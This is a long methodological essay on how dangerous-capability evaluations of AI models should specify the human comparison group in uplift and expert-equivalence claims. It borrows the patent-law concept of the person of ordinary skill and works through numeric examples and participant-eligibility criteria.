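# Defining the skilled human baseline in dangerous capability evaluations

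## What an uplift claim compares

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm. The usual subjects are biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. In some evaluations, researchers ask the model questions and grade its answers. In others, they recruit people to do the same task, give some of them the model and the rest only ordinary tools, and have specialists grade the work.

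Both kinds of evaluation tend to end in a claim that the model helps novices or that it performs like an expert. Either claim rests on a comparison, and evaluators often leave part of it out. They may not say which novices they mean, what those novices could already do, or which expert they have in mind.

### From a result to a decision

Developers of the most capable models publish safety frameworks that set out in advance how they will respond to the results of these tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the promises in these frameworks as if-then commitments, under which the developer must apply a stronger safeguard if a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold.

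OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each area of risk, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it. A model that reaches Critical, the upper threshold, needs them while it is still in development. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company treated all three models in that family as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and applied the corresponding safeguards. A month later, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. That uncertainty was enough for the company to tighten its security controls and pause internal work with Astra that did not meet them.

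Developers can also use results to clear a model for release. Reflection AI, which publishes open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), rated its Beam model's risk as "Limited" in every category it tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) defines that rating as no material change relative to comparable open-weight models.

Governments now also rely on such tests. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of frontier models, and that laws in New York and California require public reporting of safety evaluations.

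An uplift claim therefore depends heavily on how the threshold describes the people in it. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry is meaningful help, relative to the tools available in 2021, that enables "novice" actors to create known threats. To apply it, an evaluator has to know what novices could do with 2021 tools. The model's score on a biology exam is useful background, but it doesn't measure that.

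### Uplift and expert equivalence

Uplift is how much access to the model changes what a person can achieve, measured against the same kind of person without it. An expert-equivalence claim is that the model, or a person using it, performs as well as an expert. This claim compares different levels of skill, while uplift holds skill constant and varies access to the model. When the model takes the test alone, an expert-equivalence comparison may not include a user.

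How well a model performs compared with experts is different from how much it helps a novice, though people confuse the two because both sound like measures of how dangerous a model is. A model that matches experts in tests can still do little for a novice, who may ask the wrong questions, miss errors in the answers, or lack the practical skill the job needs. A model far less capable than any expert can still help a great deal if its users start from almost nothing.

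Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights tested separately for expert-level instruction and for uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) planning tasks. Specialists rated whether the model's instruction reached the level of an experienced teacher with a PhD. The researchers also compared plans by non-experts who had the model with plans by non-experts who had only internet search. The model met the bar for expert-level instruction in all four domains but met the bar for material uplift only in the radiological one. The expert bar was low, since only a tenth of the sampled work had to earn the rating. Amazon responded most strongly to the uplift finding by adding training data and content moderation aimed at the problem,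 then testing again.

Reflection AI reports that Beam scored 61% on a written test of laboratory knowledge, where a score of 31% beats the median expert. But it also reports that nine of the ten novices who used Beam on a planning task scored zero.

A single study can make both comparisons if it keeps them separate. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compares novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, which measures uplift. On the four task sets with expert scores, it also compares the AI-assisted novices with experts who had only the internet, which tests equivalence.

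The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses: any gain in human performance from AI access, help to bad actors in particular, and, in some OpenAI writing, the improvement of one model version over another, a comparison that doesn't involve people.

### Uplift as a difference

Uplift in the sense used here is a subtraction:

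**Uplift = E(score | person, task, date, tools + model) − E(score | person, task, date, tools)**

E is the expected score, or the average over many people of the kind described, and the vertical bar means "given". The person, task, date and ordinary tools are the same on both sides. Only the model differs, so any difference between the two expected scores is due to the model.

No one can attempt a task for the first time both with and without the model, so evaluators compare groups. In a randomised controlled trial, they assign people to groups by chance, which makes the groups alike on average. Paskov and colleagues call "uplift study" a misnomer because some such studies find that AI access does not improve performance. A group's average can also depend largely on very few people. In one group of ten in Reflection's trial, a single participant earned about 85% of all the points.

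Each term in the formula needs a stated value, because changing any of them can change the answer.

An uplift claim depends on who is using the model, because a beginner and a specialist do not gain the same amount from it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that states may gain less in relative terms because they can already do so much, but that a small gain could matter more in their hands. The paper recommends reporting uplift separately for each user group and level of expertise. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that industry thresholds often do not specify whether the user is a novice or an expert. Skill with AI also matters. One of the 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning.

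*Tools.* The comparison group always has some tools. Another interviewee cited studies of Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and noted that programmers had autocomplete long before it arrived. Copilot's measured gain would be larger against a bare text editor than against the tools programmers actually used.

*Task.* Evaluators usually test only one route to a harmful outcome, to keep the study feasible. A finding of no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on others. Time limits are also part of the task, since a five-hour desk exercise and an eight-week laboratory study test different things.

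An uplift result can depend on the study's date, because people get better at using AI and the free tools available to them improve. If the study were repeated six months later with similar recruits, both groups' averages might be different.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a sentence template that requires researchers to state most of this explicitly. They fill in the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its uncertainty, the comparison and the study period, and then say where the finding stops applying. A claim that does not fit the template is probably overstated.

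*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as a ratio instead of a difference. It divides the score of people with AI by the score of people without it, so 1.0 means no change. A ratio has no units, which helps when studies use different scales. It works less well when scores are low, because a rise from 1 point to 2 gives the same ratio as a rise from 35 to 70, and if unassisted people score zero the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has made possible something that was not possible before. That is reasonable if unassisted people really could not do the task, but less so if the test was too hard to register partial progress. The difference stays finite in either case and shows the size of the change in points.

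### Control conditions and baselines

Paskov and colleagues distinguish between a control condition and a baseline, which are easily confused. A control condition is the comparison group within a single study, used to identify the model's effect. A baseline is a reference point for interpreting the size of that effect and comparing it across studies or over time. A human baseline is anchored to what people can currently do or how they currently work.

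*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned novices in a laboratory trial to work with AI models or with the internet. The internet group was the control condition. If the trial had also timed working technicians on the same tasks, the technicians' results would have been a human baseline. The control group's score can also serve as a baseline when later researchers compare their own results with it.

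Changing the control condition changes the effect a study estimates, while changing the human baseline changes only how important that effect appears. Researchers also cannot randomly assign people to be experts, so the experts in a human baseline differ from novices in age, motivation and much else besides skill.

The choice of control group limited what Reflection AI's trial could show. Ten novices used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. This design can test whether Beam helps more than a model already in circulation, although 20 people are too few to settle that question. Reflection also concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, but it had to infer this from the low scores in both groups because no group worked without AI.

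### One set of scores, four results

Suppose evaluators set a task marked out of 100 and randomly assign novices to three groups. The first group has only internet search and averages 20. The second has search and an older AI model, and averages 32. The third has search and the model under test, and averages 35. Using only search, an ordinary practitioner in the field scores 50 on the same task and a leading specialist scores 70.

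| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tested model against search alone | 35 − 20 | 15 points of uplift |
| Tested model against the older model | 35 − 32 | 3 points of uplift |
| Share of the gap to the practitioner that the model closes | (35 − 20) ÷ (50 − 20) | 50% |
| Share of the gap to the specialist that the model closes | (35 − 20) ÷ (70 − 20) | 30% |

From these scores, a worried observer could accurately write that the model takes novices halfway to professional competence, and the developer could just as accurately write that it adds three points to what people can already get.

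The first two rows measure uplift against different control conditions. The last two use the same uplift of 15 points and change only the human baseline. Neither of these is a claim of expert equivalence, which would fail here against either expert because 35 is well below 50. The percentages also depend on where the novices start. Measured from the older model's 32, the tested model closes about 17% of the gap to the practitioner and 8% of the gap to the specialist.

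One of Gupta and colleagues' conditions for material uplift is a gain of at least 10% of the scale, or 10 points here. The model meets this condition when compared with search but not when compared with the older model. If the other conditions gave the same results, the choice of comparison group would decide whether the developer had to add safeguards.

Which row is right depends on the question. The 15-point difference measures how much the model adds for someone who would otherwise have only a search engine. The 3-point difference measures how much this release adds for people who already have the older model, so it is relevant only if the novices of concern can get the older model. Frameworks differ on which baseline to use. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline, while Microsoft's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), considers what a model adds to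 the tools now available, including open-weight models.

### Four choices

The threat under study usually determines the task. The evaluator must still choose who the people in the comparison are, what level of skill they represent, which tools they may use, and the date of the comparison. Patent law requires the same choices, because an invention can be patented only if it would not have been obvious, at a fixed date and given what was then public, to a hypothetical practitioner of ordinary skill. Courts and patent offices have spent decades deciding who that practitioner is and what they know, and they are now debating whether to assume that the practitioner uses AI tools.

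## How patent law defines the person of ordinary skill

A patent lets its owner stop others from making or using an invention for a limited number of years. Under section 103 of the US Patent Act, an invention that is new and useful still cannot be patented if it would have been obvious, before the application's filing date, to "a person having ordinary skill in the art". American writers often shorten this phrase to PHOSITA, while the term in European patent law is "the skilled person". "Art" here means a technical field, and "prior art" means what was publicly known before the filing date.

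The obviousness test exists because a patent burdens everyone else. If any competent practitioner would soon have produced the same thing, the public bears that burden and gets nothing for it. In *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex* (2007), the leading modern decision on obviousness, the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that patents on advances that would have come in the ordinary course hold back progress (excerpted in KEI's *A person of ordinary skill not an automaton*).

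American judges did not always apply such a test. *People Having Ordinary Skills in the Arts* (Traficonte and Armstrong, 2024) recounts an 1825 case about a shingle-making machine, in which Justice Joseph Story held that novelty and usefulness were enough for a patent. The Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Hotchkiss v. Greenwood* (1851). It threw out a patent on a doorknob made of clay or porcelain instead of metal or wood, because making it took no more skill than that of "an ordinary mechanic acquainted with the business." Congress added the ordinary practitioner standard to the patent statute in 1952.

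*Graham v. John Deere* (1966) set out the steps that courts still follow. Courts first establish what the prior art contained, how the claimed invention differs from it, and what level of skill was ordinary in the field. They then ask whether the difference would have been obvious to someone with that level of skill.

### The field

Courts first decide which field the person works in. In a case about a patent on beehive hinges, the field could have been beekeeping or fasteners, and the court chose fasteners because a beekeeper only uses the hinge. The European Patent Office (EPO) reports a similar ruling by one of its appeal boards, which found that driving a car every day gives someone an average user's knowledge of cars but does not make them a skilled person in the field.

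The choice of field can decide a case. In *Daiichi Sankyo v. Apotex* (2007), a trial court found that the invention in a drug patent was not obvious. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, held that the person of ordinary skill was a specialist, not the generalist professional the trial court had assumed, and reversed the finding.

Ni (2026) observes in *The Struggling Hypothetical* that those attacking a patent usually argue for a narrow field and a highly skilled person in it, because this makes the invention look more obvious. Patent owners sometimes argue for a specialist too, because a narrow field can keep damaging documents from other fields out of the case.

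### The level of skill

*In re GPAC* (1995) lists the evidence that courts may use to set the level of skill:

- the types of problem that people in the field meet
- the solutions they already had for those problems
- how quickly innovations arrive
- how sophisticated the technology is
- how educated the active workers in the field are

The list is not exhaustive, and its factors have no set weights. It also describes the field more than the person, so the court has to infer from the state of the field what an ordinary practitioner could do.

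Patent decisions usually define the person of ordinary skill by a degree and a number of years of experience. In *Mylan v. Merck* (2021), a dispute over a drug compound, the Patent Office's appeal board accepted a doctorate in chemistry, pharmacy or a related subject with at least two years' experience in drug development, including an understanding of how to select a salt form of a drug. It also accepted a master's degree with five years of the same experience, or a bachelor's degree with seven. The definition treats people with these three backgrounds as interchangeable but doesn't require anyone to check that they would perform alike.

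Courts sometimes define the person of ordinary skill as a team. In *Novartis v. Accord* (2020), about a treatment for multiple sclerosis, a federal trial court described a multidisciplinary research team that included a neurology PhD or a physician with several years of experience treating the disease, or both, together with a pharmacologist experienced in drug development. The Federal Circuit later reversed the judgment, so the definition is useful as an example of drafting but not as authority. Traficonte and Armstrong argue that teams should become the normal standard, because teams now produce most inventions and because a step may be obvious to a team with varied expertise even if no single member, however able, would have seen it. Evaluators also have to choose between individuals and teams, since three specialists working together are a different baseline from the average of three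 specialists working alone.

The *GPAC* factors do not mention equipment, but courts take it into account. In *In re Kubin* (2009), a case about a gene, the Federal Circuit stressed that the relevant laboratory techniques were well known and reliable. European law is more explicit. According to the EPO's summary of its case law, the skilled person is an experienced practitioner of average knowledge and ability who has the normal means and capacity for routine work and experimentation. This person can therefore run the field's ordinary tests as well as read about them. (Whether those normal means now include AI tools is in dispute, more so since the Federal Circuit's *AliveCor v. Apple* decision in 2025.)

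### Ordinary skill and expert skill

The Federal Circuit has said that the person of ordinary skill is not the judge, a layman, someone skilled in a remote field or a genius in the relevant field. The distinction between an ordinary practitioner and an expert is harder to maintain.

In *McCoy v. Heal Systems* (2021), the Patent Office's board had found that a person of ordinary skill would have access to an expert, and the patent owner objected that this raised the standard. The Federal Circuit upheld the board's decision because the owner could not show that expert knowledge had led the board to a wrong conclusion. But the court contrasted ordinary skill with expert skill, and *Person Having Ordinary Skill In The Art (“PHOSITA”)*, a digest by the law firm Klarquist, treats the decision as a warning that the ordinary practitioner is not an expert. Practitioners in some fields can normally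 consult an expert, but that access does not make them experts themselves.

Patent law asks what a person of ordinary skill would have found obvious. If courts instead asked what the best people in a field would have found obvious, they would refuse patents on inventions that the field would not otherwise have had for years.

"Ordinary" is relative to the field, and in some fields people of ordinary skill are highly trained. The chemist with a doctorate and two years in drug development has only ordinary skill for the purposes of *Mylan*. An AI evaluator who recruited the same chemist might well call her an expert and report that a model matching her performs at expert level, though in patent terms it would have matched ordinary skill. Calling someone an expert does little to establish how skilled they are. In the same line of cases, the EPO's boards call the skilled person an expert in a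 technical field and give that person only average abilities.

Patent trials also distinguish the expert witness from the person of ordinary skill. Klarquist notes a 2022 ruling that an expert witness must have at least ordinary skill in the field, and many have far more. The witness testifies about what a person of ordinary skill would have known and done. Specialists who grade novices' work or predict how far a novice would get face a similar task, and the same temptation to assume that what is easy for them is easy for someone less skilled.

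### Creativity, knowledge and date

Two people with the same degree can differ in how readily they put ideas together, so courts also have to decide how inventive the person of ordinary skill is. In *KSR*, the Supreme Court considered whether it was obvious to combine an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor, both of which already existed. The Court described a person of "ordinary creativity, not an automaton", who can often fit the teachings of several patents together like pieces of a puzzle. Some earlier decisions had assumed a less capable person. In 1985, the Federal Circuit described someone who follows conventional wisdom and does not set out to innovate.

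Ni finds no settled upper limit on how much creativity counts as ordinary. The EPO's boards assume the skilled person has no inventive capability, yet expect that person to look constantly for alternatives and remove defects. American judges often settle the question by appealing to "common sense". *The Ghost in the Patent System* (Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen, 2022) cites research showing that reliance on common sense in obviousness decisions rose from 3% before *KSR* to about 20% after it. The Federal Circuit has since insisted that judges who invoke common sense support it with evidence and reasons.

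Courts presume that the person of ordinary skill knows all the relevant prior art, which no real practitioner does. In a 1966 decision, *In re Winslow*, the court said to picture the inventor in a workshop with every relevant document hanging on the walls. A document counts however obscure it is and whatever language it is in. Patent applications can count from their filing dates, even though nobody outside the patent office could have read them before they were published. Confidential company files and private databases do not count, because the public had no access to them.

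Obviousness is judged against what was public before the filing date, not against later disclosures or what the judge has learned from the patent itself. In the United States, the cutoff was the date of the invention until Congress changed the law in 2011. One of the EPO's boards explained that what is obvious at the filing date cannot depend on the content of the application. This rule guards against hindsight, since most solutions look simple to someone who has just read them.

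### One level of skill, two opposite effects

Patent law uses the same person in a second test, called enablement. In return for a patent, the inventor must publish a description good enough to let "any person skilled in the art" make and use the invention. Courts ask whether such a person could follow the description without undue experimentation.

*Is Patent Law Technology-Specific?* (Burk and Lemley, 2001) describes how raising the level of skill both helps and hurts the patent owner. A more skilled person can fill gaps in a thin description, so the inventor has to disclose less. But that person would also have found more inventions obvious, so fewer qualify for a patent.

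Burk and Lemley found that the Federal Circuit assumed the most skill in software cases and the least in biotechnology cases. In software, the court accepted patents that described what a program did without any code or flowcharts. One opinion called writing the program "a mere clerical function to a skilled programmer". If programmers are that skilled, much software should also be obvious to them. In biotechnology, the court held that a description of the rat insulin gene was not enough to support a claim to the insulin genes of mammals in general. It also held that a gene could be non-obvious even though the prior art gave part of the protein's sequence and a method for finding the gene, because nobody could have predicted the exact DNA sequence.

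Burk and Lemley thought it proper for the level of skill to differ between industries. They objected that the court had formed its picture of both fields in older cases and had not updated it. *Kubin*, in which the court considered reliable laboratory methods, came eight years after they wrote.

Evaluators ask whether people could have done the task without the model, which resembles the test for obviousness, and whether they could do it from what the model tells them, which resembles the test for enablement. The model makes the difference between failure and success only when the first answer is no and the second is yes. Both answers are more likely to be yes when the people are more skilled.

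In the invented scores used earlier, novices averaged 20 with search alone and 35 with search and the tested model, while ordinary practitioners averaged 50 with search. If practitioners who also have the model average 56, uplift is 15 points for novices and 6 for practitioners. Moving the baseline from novices to practitioners therefore cuts the measured uplift by more than half, even though practitioners with the model score 21 points higher than novices with it. A reader who sees only "6 points of uplift" might take it for the more reassuring result.

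Uplift may be largest for people of intermediate skill, who can follow a good answer but could not have produced it. People far below the level of the task may be unable to use the answer, so uplift does not always shrink as skill rises.

The parallel also exposes an easy mistake, which is to change the baseline partway through an argument. Someone may argue that the information is harmless because any competent person could find it online, and then that the model's instructions are harmless because a novice could not follow them. Both claims may be true, but the first assumes a skilled person and the second an unskilled one, and this switch makes the model look harmless on both counts.

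American courts generally use the same person of ordinary skill to judge both obviousness and enablement. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen would instead use a working researcher for obviousness and, for enablement, a user who lacks the researcher's unwritten know-how, so that inventors would have to explain more. Golden (2024), in *The Patent Act and the Artisan Perspective*, is not persuaded, although he points out that the statute words the two standards differently. Uplift is the difference between what the same person can do with and without an AI model, so evaluators need the courts' existing rule, whichever approach is better for patents.

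### How little courts specify

Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen found that judges do not spend much of their time working out who the skilled person is, despite all this doctrine. They identified 7,053 US opinions that mentioned patents and the skilled person, and drew a random sample of 690 for trained readers to code. They then graded 500 opinions on how much reasoning each gave about the person. Of these, 318 made at least one ruling on the subject.

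Courts gave little or no reasoning or evidence for most of the rulings. Trial courts gave limited support in 12% of opinions and appeals courts in 6%, and neither gave thorough support in more than 3%. The official factors for setting the level of skill rarely appeared. The most common, the type of problems met in the field, appeared in just over 4% of the opinions with a ruling, or about 13 of them. Opinions were no more thorough when the patent combined distant technical fields, though the skilled person should be hardest to identify in those cases. *KSR* made little difference, with references to the skilled person rising from 1.45 to 1.68 per thousand words in the five years after it.

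In *Graham*, the Supreme Court told courts to determine the level of ordinary skill. It then declared that a person of ordinary skill would have seen at once what to do, but it did not describe that person's expertise.

Golden suggests that opinions may be short because the parties often agree on a definition or tell the court that their rival definitions lead to the same result, so short opinions don't prove that judges are careless. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen's figures are consistent with Golden's explanation. They read the briefs in 101 appeals and found arguments about the lower court's treatment of the person of ordinary skill in only 11. The Federal Circuit also allows a court to skip a finding on the level of skill where the prior art itself reflects that level and nobody has shown a need for testimony.

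Golden has a further explanation, which matters more for evaluators. A court might define the skilled person as someone with a degree in mechanical engineering and four years' experience designing tractor-drawn ploughs. A judge without that background still does not know what someone with those credentials can do, and the case depends on that. Judges therefore rely on documents and on witnesses who interpret them.

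When a developer reports that its participants were "PhD-level biologists", readers have to infer what those people can do from their credentials, much as a judge does for the person of ordinary skill. Unlike the judge, the developer can find out by giving them the task.

### Where the analogy fails

The person of ordinary skill is a legal fiction, so a court cannot test that person on a task. Burk and Lemley stress that the figure represents a legal standard, not the capability of any individual or group. The EPO's boards likewise hold that no inventor, examiner or board member can be equated with the skilled person. Patent cases do include evidence about real people, such as others' failed attempts to solve the same problem. That evidence only informs a judgment about the fictional person, whereas in an evaluation the performance of real people is the result.

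The presumption that the skilled person knows everything public is the part of the legal fiction that would do the most harm if evaluators borrowed it. It makes sense in patent law. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen note that it can encourage inventors to search widely and that it spares courts from arguing over which documents a practitioner would have found, though they doubt that it serves the aims of the obviousness test. A real novice has to find the right paper, recognise it, understand it and notice where it conflicts with another. A model may help with every one of those steps. If an evaluator assumed that the novice already knew everything public, the measurement would exclude all of that help, and a model that only gathered and explained published material would show no uplift by definition. The fact that information is already on the internet therefore doesn't show that a model provides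 no uplift, even though it is a good argument against a patent.

The legal person also has a single level of skill, because courts need a yes or no answer to whether an invention would have been obvious to that person. Real participants vary in skill, as the lone high scorer in Reflection AI's trial showed. Patent law deliberately excludes exceptional talent, but an evaluator who did the same could miss the people most likely to succeed, who may matter most when the concern is severe harm.

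In litigation, a party that proposes a convenient level of skill usually faces another party with the opposite interest, but a developer that tests its own model may choose the definition alone. Like Ni's litigants, the developer has an incentive to choose a convenient level, because a more skilled comparison group will often make the model's contribution look smaller.

### What evaluators can borrow

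The questions courts ask about the person of ordinary skill are more useful to evaluators than the answers courts reach. A court that defines this person properly names the field, states the level of skill in terms that someone else could apply, considers what techniques were available and specifies the date. Evaluators can do the same before they recruit anyone. Instead of "novices", they might specify people who have a bachelor's degree in a science other than biology, have done no laboratory work since, and are tested in March 2026 with a search engine and the published literature but no AI model. Critics can object to any part of that description, and another team can recruit people who match it.

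The definition in *Mylan* is a good model for specifying the level of skill because it lists the combinations of training and experience that qualify. The evaluator can also test whether people who qualify through different combinations get similar scores, which the board did not do.

Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen find that the case law confuses two questions about the person of ordinary skill. One is who that person should be, which is partly a question of policy because it depends on what the test is meant to achieve, and the other is what such a person can do, which is a question of fact. Courts rarely say which one they are answering, and they infer behaviour from a list of credentials. Evaluators likewise need to choose whose abilities matter based on the threat, and to give a reason for that choice. They then need to measure those abilities, because neither the developer's intuition nor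 a job title can establish them.

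## Choosing whose performance to measure

Evaluators should choose participants based on the decision that the result will inform. A developer's decision usually depends on a capability threshold, and the threshold's definition often specifies the kind of person the model might help. Participants should resemble that kind of person as closely as recruitment allows.

### The people in the thresholds

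OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry concerns help to novices. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which excludes people who have never studied science. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if it can use laboratory equipment to produce a biological threat from start to finish on its own.

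OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and EU legal requirements, repeats these descriptions as Tiers 2 and 3. It adds a Tier 1 for models that offer little beyond a search engine or give experts only minor uplift. Experts therefore appear in both the lowest and highest tiers, which differ in how much the model helps them and in whether the threat is new.

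OpenAI still used both thresholds in November 2026, when its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) listed separate evaluations for High and Critical biological capabilities. Their wording may change, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) commits the company to revising its Preparedness Framework.

Other organisations describe the person differently. Gupta and colleagues collected phrases from several frameworks, in versions from as early as 2023. Amazon's framework refers to a "non-subject matter expert", while Anthropic's uses the word "undergraduate" to set the level and Google DeepMind's uses "medium resourced". Draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, mentions both "non-experts" and a "lone actor".

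These phrases describe different attributes. "Undergraduate" refers to education, "medium resourced" to money and equipment, and "lone" to the number of people. A retired virologist working in a garage is a lone actor with few resources, but not a novice. A trial with first-year science students can provide evidence about OpenAI's novice, but much less about a medium-resourced group, which might hire a specialist.

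Some thresholds don't specify a user, such as OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, which describes a model that removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. In the newer framework, OpenAI specifies "small organizations", which suggests that evaluators should test small teams. Evaluators who test individuals working alone would need to explain how their results apply to that threshold.

OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement requires the model to help the company's own researchers as much as OpenAI thinks "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would. The threshold therefore concerns the researchers' performance, and the engineer is the standard for how much the model must help them. Comparing the model's test scores with those of mid-career engineers would test expert equivalence instead.

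### Different thresholds need different control groups

Each description calls for its own comparison:

| OpenAI threshold | Who uses the model | Who they are compared with |
|---|---|---|
| High, biology and chemistry | Novices | Novices without the model |
| Critical, biology and chemistry (new threat) | Experts | Experts without the model |
| Critical, biology and chemistry (full automation) | Nobody | Nobody; the evaluator checks whether the model finishes the work |
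| High, AI self-improvement | OpenAI researchers | OpenAI researchers with a human engineer as assistant |

A novice trial cannot show whether a model meets the expert threshold. In the invented scores used earlier, the model raised novices from 20 to 35, and leading specialists scored 70 with search alone. Those novice scores are consistent with the model raising the specialists to 71, because they already know the information it provides, or to 90, because only they know what to ask it.

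A trial in which experts gain nothing doesn't clear a model for novices either.

Novices and experts need to be tested on different tasks. OpenAI's novice threshold concerns known threats. Experts may already score close to the maximum on tasks involving these threats, which would leave little room to detect improvement. The expert threshold concerns new threats, so its test needs problems that the experts cannot already solve.

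One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk is that the threat actor in question could not already cause the harm with existing tools. This supports comparing actors who use the model with similar actors who have only existing tools.

### A floor and a ceiling

The term "novice" sets an upper limit on skill, but a study also needs a lower limit. Gupta and colleagues set both limits for each type of weapon. Their non-expert has some, but very little, technical education in a relevant science.

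| Domain | Least training allowed | Most training allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | One completed college-level course in chemistry or a related subject | An unfinished major or minor in chemistry or a related field |
| Biological | One completed college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or a related life science | An unfinished major or minor in biology or a related field |
| Radiological | One completed college-level course covering radiation | An unfinished major or minor in physics or a related field, including some radiation or nuclear coursework |
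| Nuclear | None | Two courses in nuclear science |

Advanced high-school classes count towards the minimum. Courses must be relevant to the threat, so anatomy, nutrition and ecology do not count in biology. In the chemical and biological domains, the upper limit also allows professional or recreational experience equivalent to the unfinished degree.

Gupta and colleagues exclude people below the floor for two reasons. Someone with no technical education could not act on the model's instructions, and would face so many other obstacles that success would be implausible even with a very capable model. They make an exception for the nuclear domain, where the main concern is the theft and smuggling of material. No ordinary course teaches those skills, and introductory nuclear physics covers little about weapon design, so they saw no useful difference between someone with no training and someone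 with a little.

Requiring participants to have some background fits OpenAI's threshold, which does the same. The requirement is weaker as a judgement about risk, because it assumes a limit on how much models can help people without that background. A model that explains every unfamiliar term and corrects each misunderstanding may remove some of the obstacles that made untrained people seem harmless, and a study that excludes these people cannot detect the change. Adding a small group with no training would test the assumption, and the group would be easy to recruit.

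Gupta and colleagues also exclude people above the ceiling. They argue that such people could already plan or carry out an attack. This is overstated, since someone with a completed chemistry minor is far from able to carry out a chemical attack. They also argue that the question in most safety frameworks is whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat. That argument is sound for a novice threshold but not for OpenAI's Critical threshold.

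The ceiling leaves out graduates and working technicians, who know much more than the participants but may be far from expert in weapons. If uplift is greatest for people of intermediate skill, the study could miss the group that gains most.

Their remaining argument is that skilled participants would inflate the measured effect, because researchers would mistake existing ability for help from the model. That can happen in a study without a control group. In a randomised trial, existing ability raises scores in both the group with the model and the control group, and including skilled people usually lowers the measured uplift.

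The earlier numbers show this. Novices score 20 without the model and 35 with it, and practitioners score 50 and 56. Take a trial of 20 people, ten in each group, in which four supposed novices are really practitioners:

| Practitioners in the model group | Practitioners in the control group | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 39.2 − 26 = 13.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 41.3 − 23 = 18.3 |
| 1 | 3 | 37.1 − 29 = 8.1 |

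If practitioners are split evenly between the groups, the estimate slightly understates the novices' true uplift of 15 points. An uneven split can make the estimate much too high or too low. Large imbalances are rare in big randomized trials but common in one this size. The better reason to exclude practitioners is that their results don't measure novice uplift and add noise to the estimate.

### Alternative routes to the same skill

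Formal education is a poor guide to skill when people can learn the same things at work or at home. Patent definitions such as the one in *Mylan v. Merck* allow for this by accepting more experience in place of a higher degree. Gupta and colleagues' criteria similarly accept "equivalent professional/recreational experience", but they don't specify how much experience is equivalent to an unfinished degree, so whoever vets the applicants has to decide.

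In the patent format, meeting any one of the alternatives is enough to qualify, so evaluators who adapt it to set a maximum should disqualify anyone who exceeds any one of the limits. A rule that mentions only degrees would count as a novice someone who has no biology degree but has worked for six years as a laboratory technician, which is far above any sensible limit on experience.

Imaginary applicants are a good way to find gaps. Here is how four might fare under the criteria for biology:

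| Applicant | Result | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Microbiology major one semester from graduating | Eligible | Has nearly all the training of a graduate |
| Office worker who completed a biology minor 15 years ago | Excluded | May remember very little |
| Doctoral student in physics with one cell biology course | Eligible | Reads scientific papers for a living |
| Hobbyist with years of practical experience and no courses | Excluded | Falls below the floor on paper, though more capable than many who meet it |

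Gupta and colleagues checked every applicant by hand and may have caught some cases like these. The physics student would be the hardest to catch, because the criteria measure knowledge of the field, not general research ability. A novice group of doctoral students from neighbouring sciences could meet the written criteria and still perform much better than the people the threshold describes.

Strict rules also make recruitment harder. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and over 2,000 registered, but only 527 ended up in the study. They recruited through professors, university mailing lists and social media, which probably favoured people in or near universities. Two people whose only chemistry training is the same course may differ a great deal if one is still a student and the other left education ten years ago.

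### Standing in for an attacker

Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so even with a perfect rule about training, they have to use students and professionals instead. Paskov and colleagues warn that these substitutes differ systematically from real adversaries in their motivations, incentives and constraints. Cost can force a substitution even when the people of interest are easy to find. Paskov and colleagues interviewed someone who studied AI in legal work using law students, because practising lawyers charged too much.

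A difference between the stand-ins and real attackers biases the uplift estimate only if it changes one side of the subtraction more than the other:

**Error in uplift = (stand-ins' score − attackers' score, with the model) − (stand-ins' score − attackers' score, without it)**

If attackers would score ten points higher than the stand-ins in both conditions, the error is zero. The error is positive when the study overstates the uplift attackers would get and negative when the study understates it.

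#### Persistence

Participants in Gupta and colleagues' study had six hours to write a plan. One group returned for another four hours to revise its plans with the model. The researchers told the graders that a real adversary might have weeks or months, and asked them not to penalise brief notes if the participant could clearly have supplied more detail. These instructions correct for lack of time to write, but graders cannot know what a participant would have discovered with weeks or months to work.

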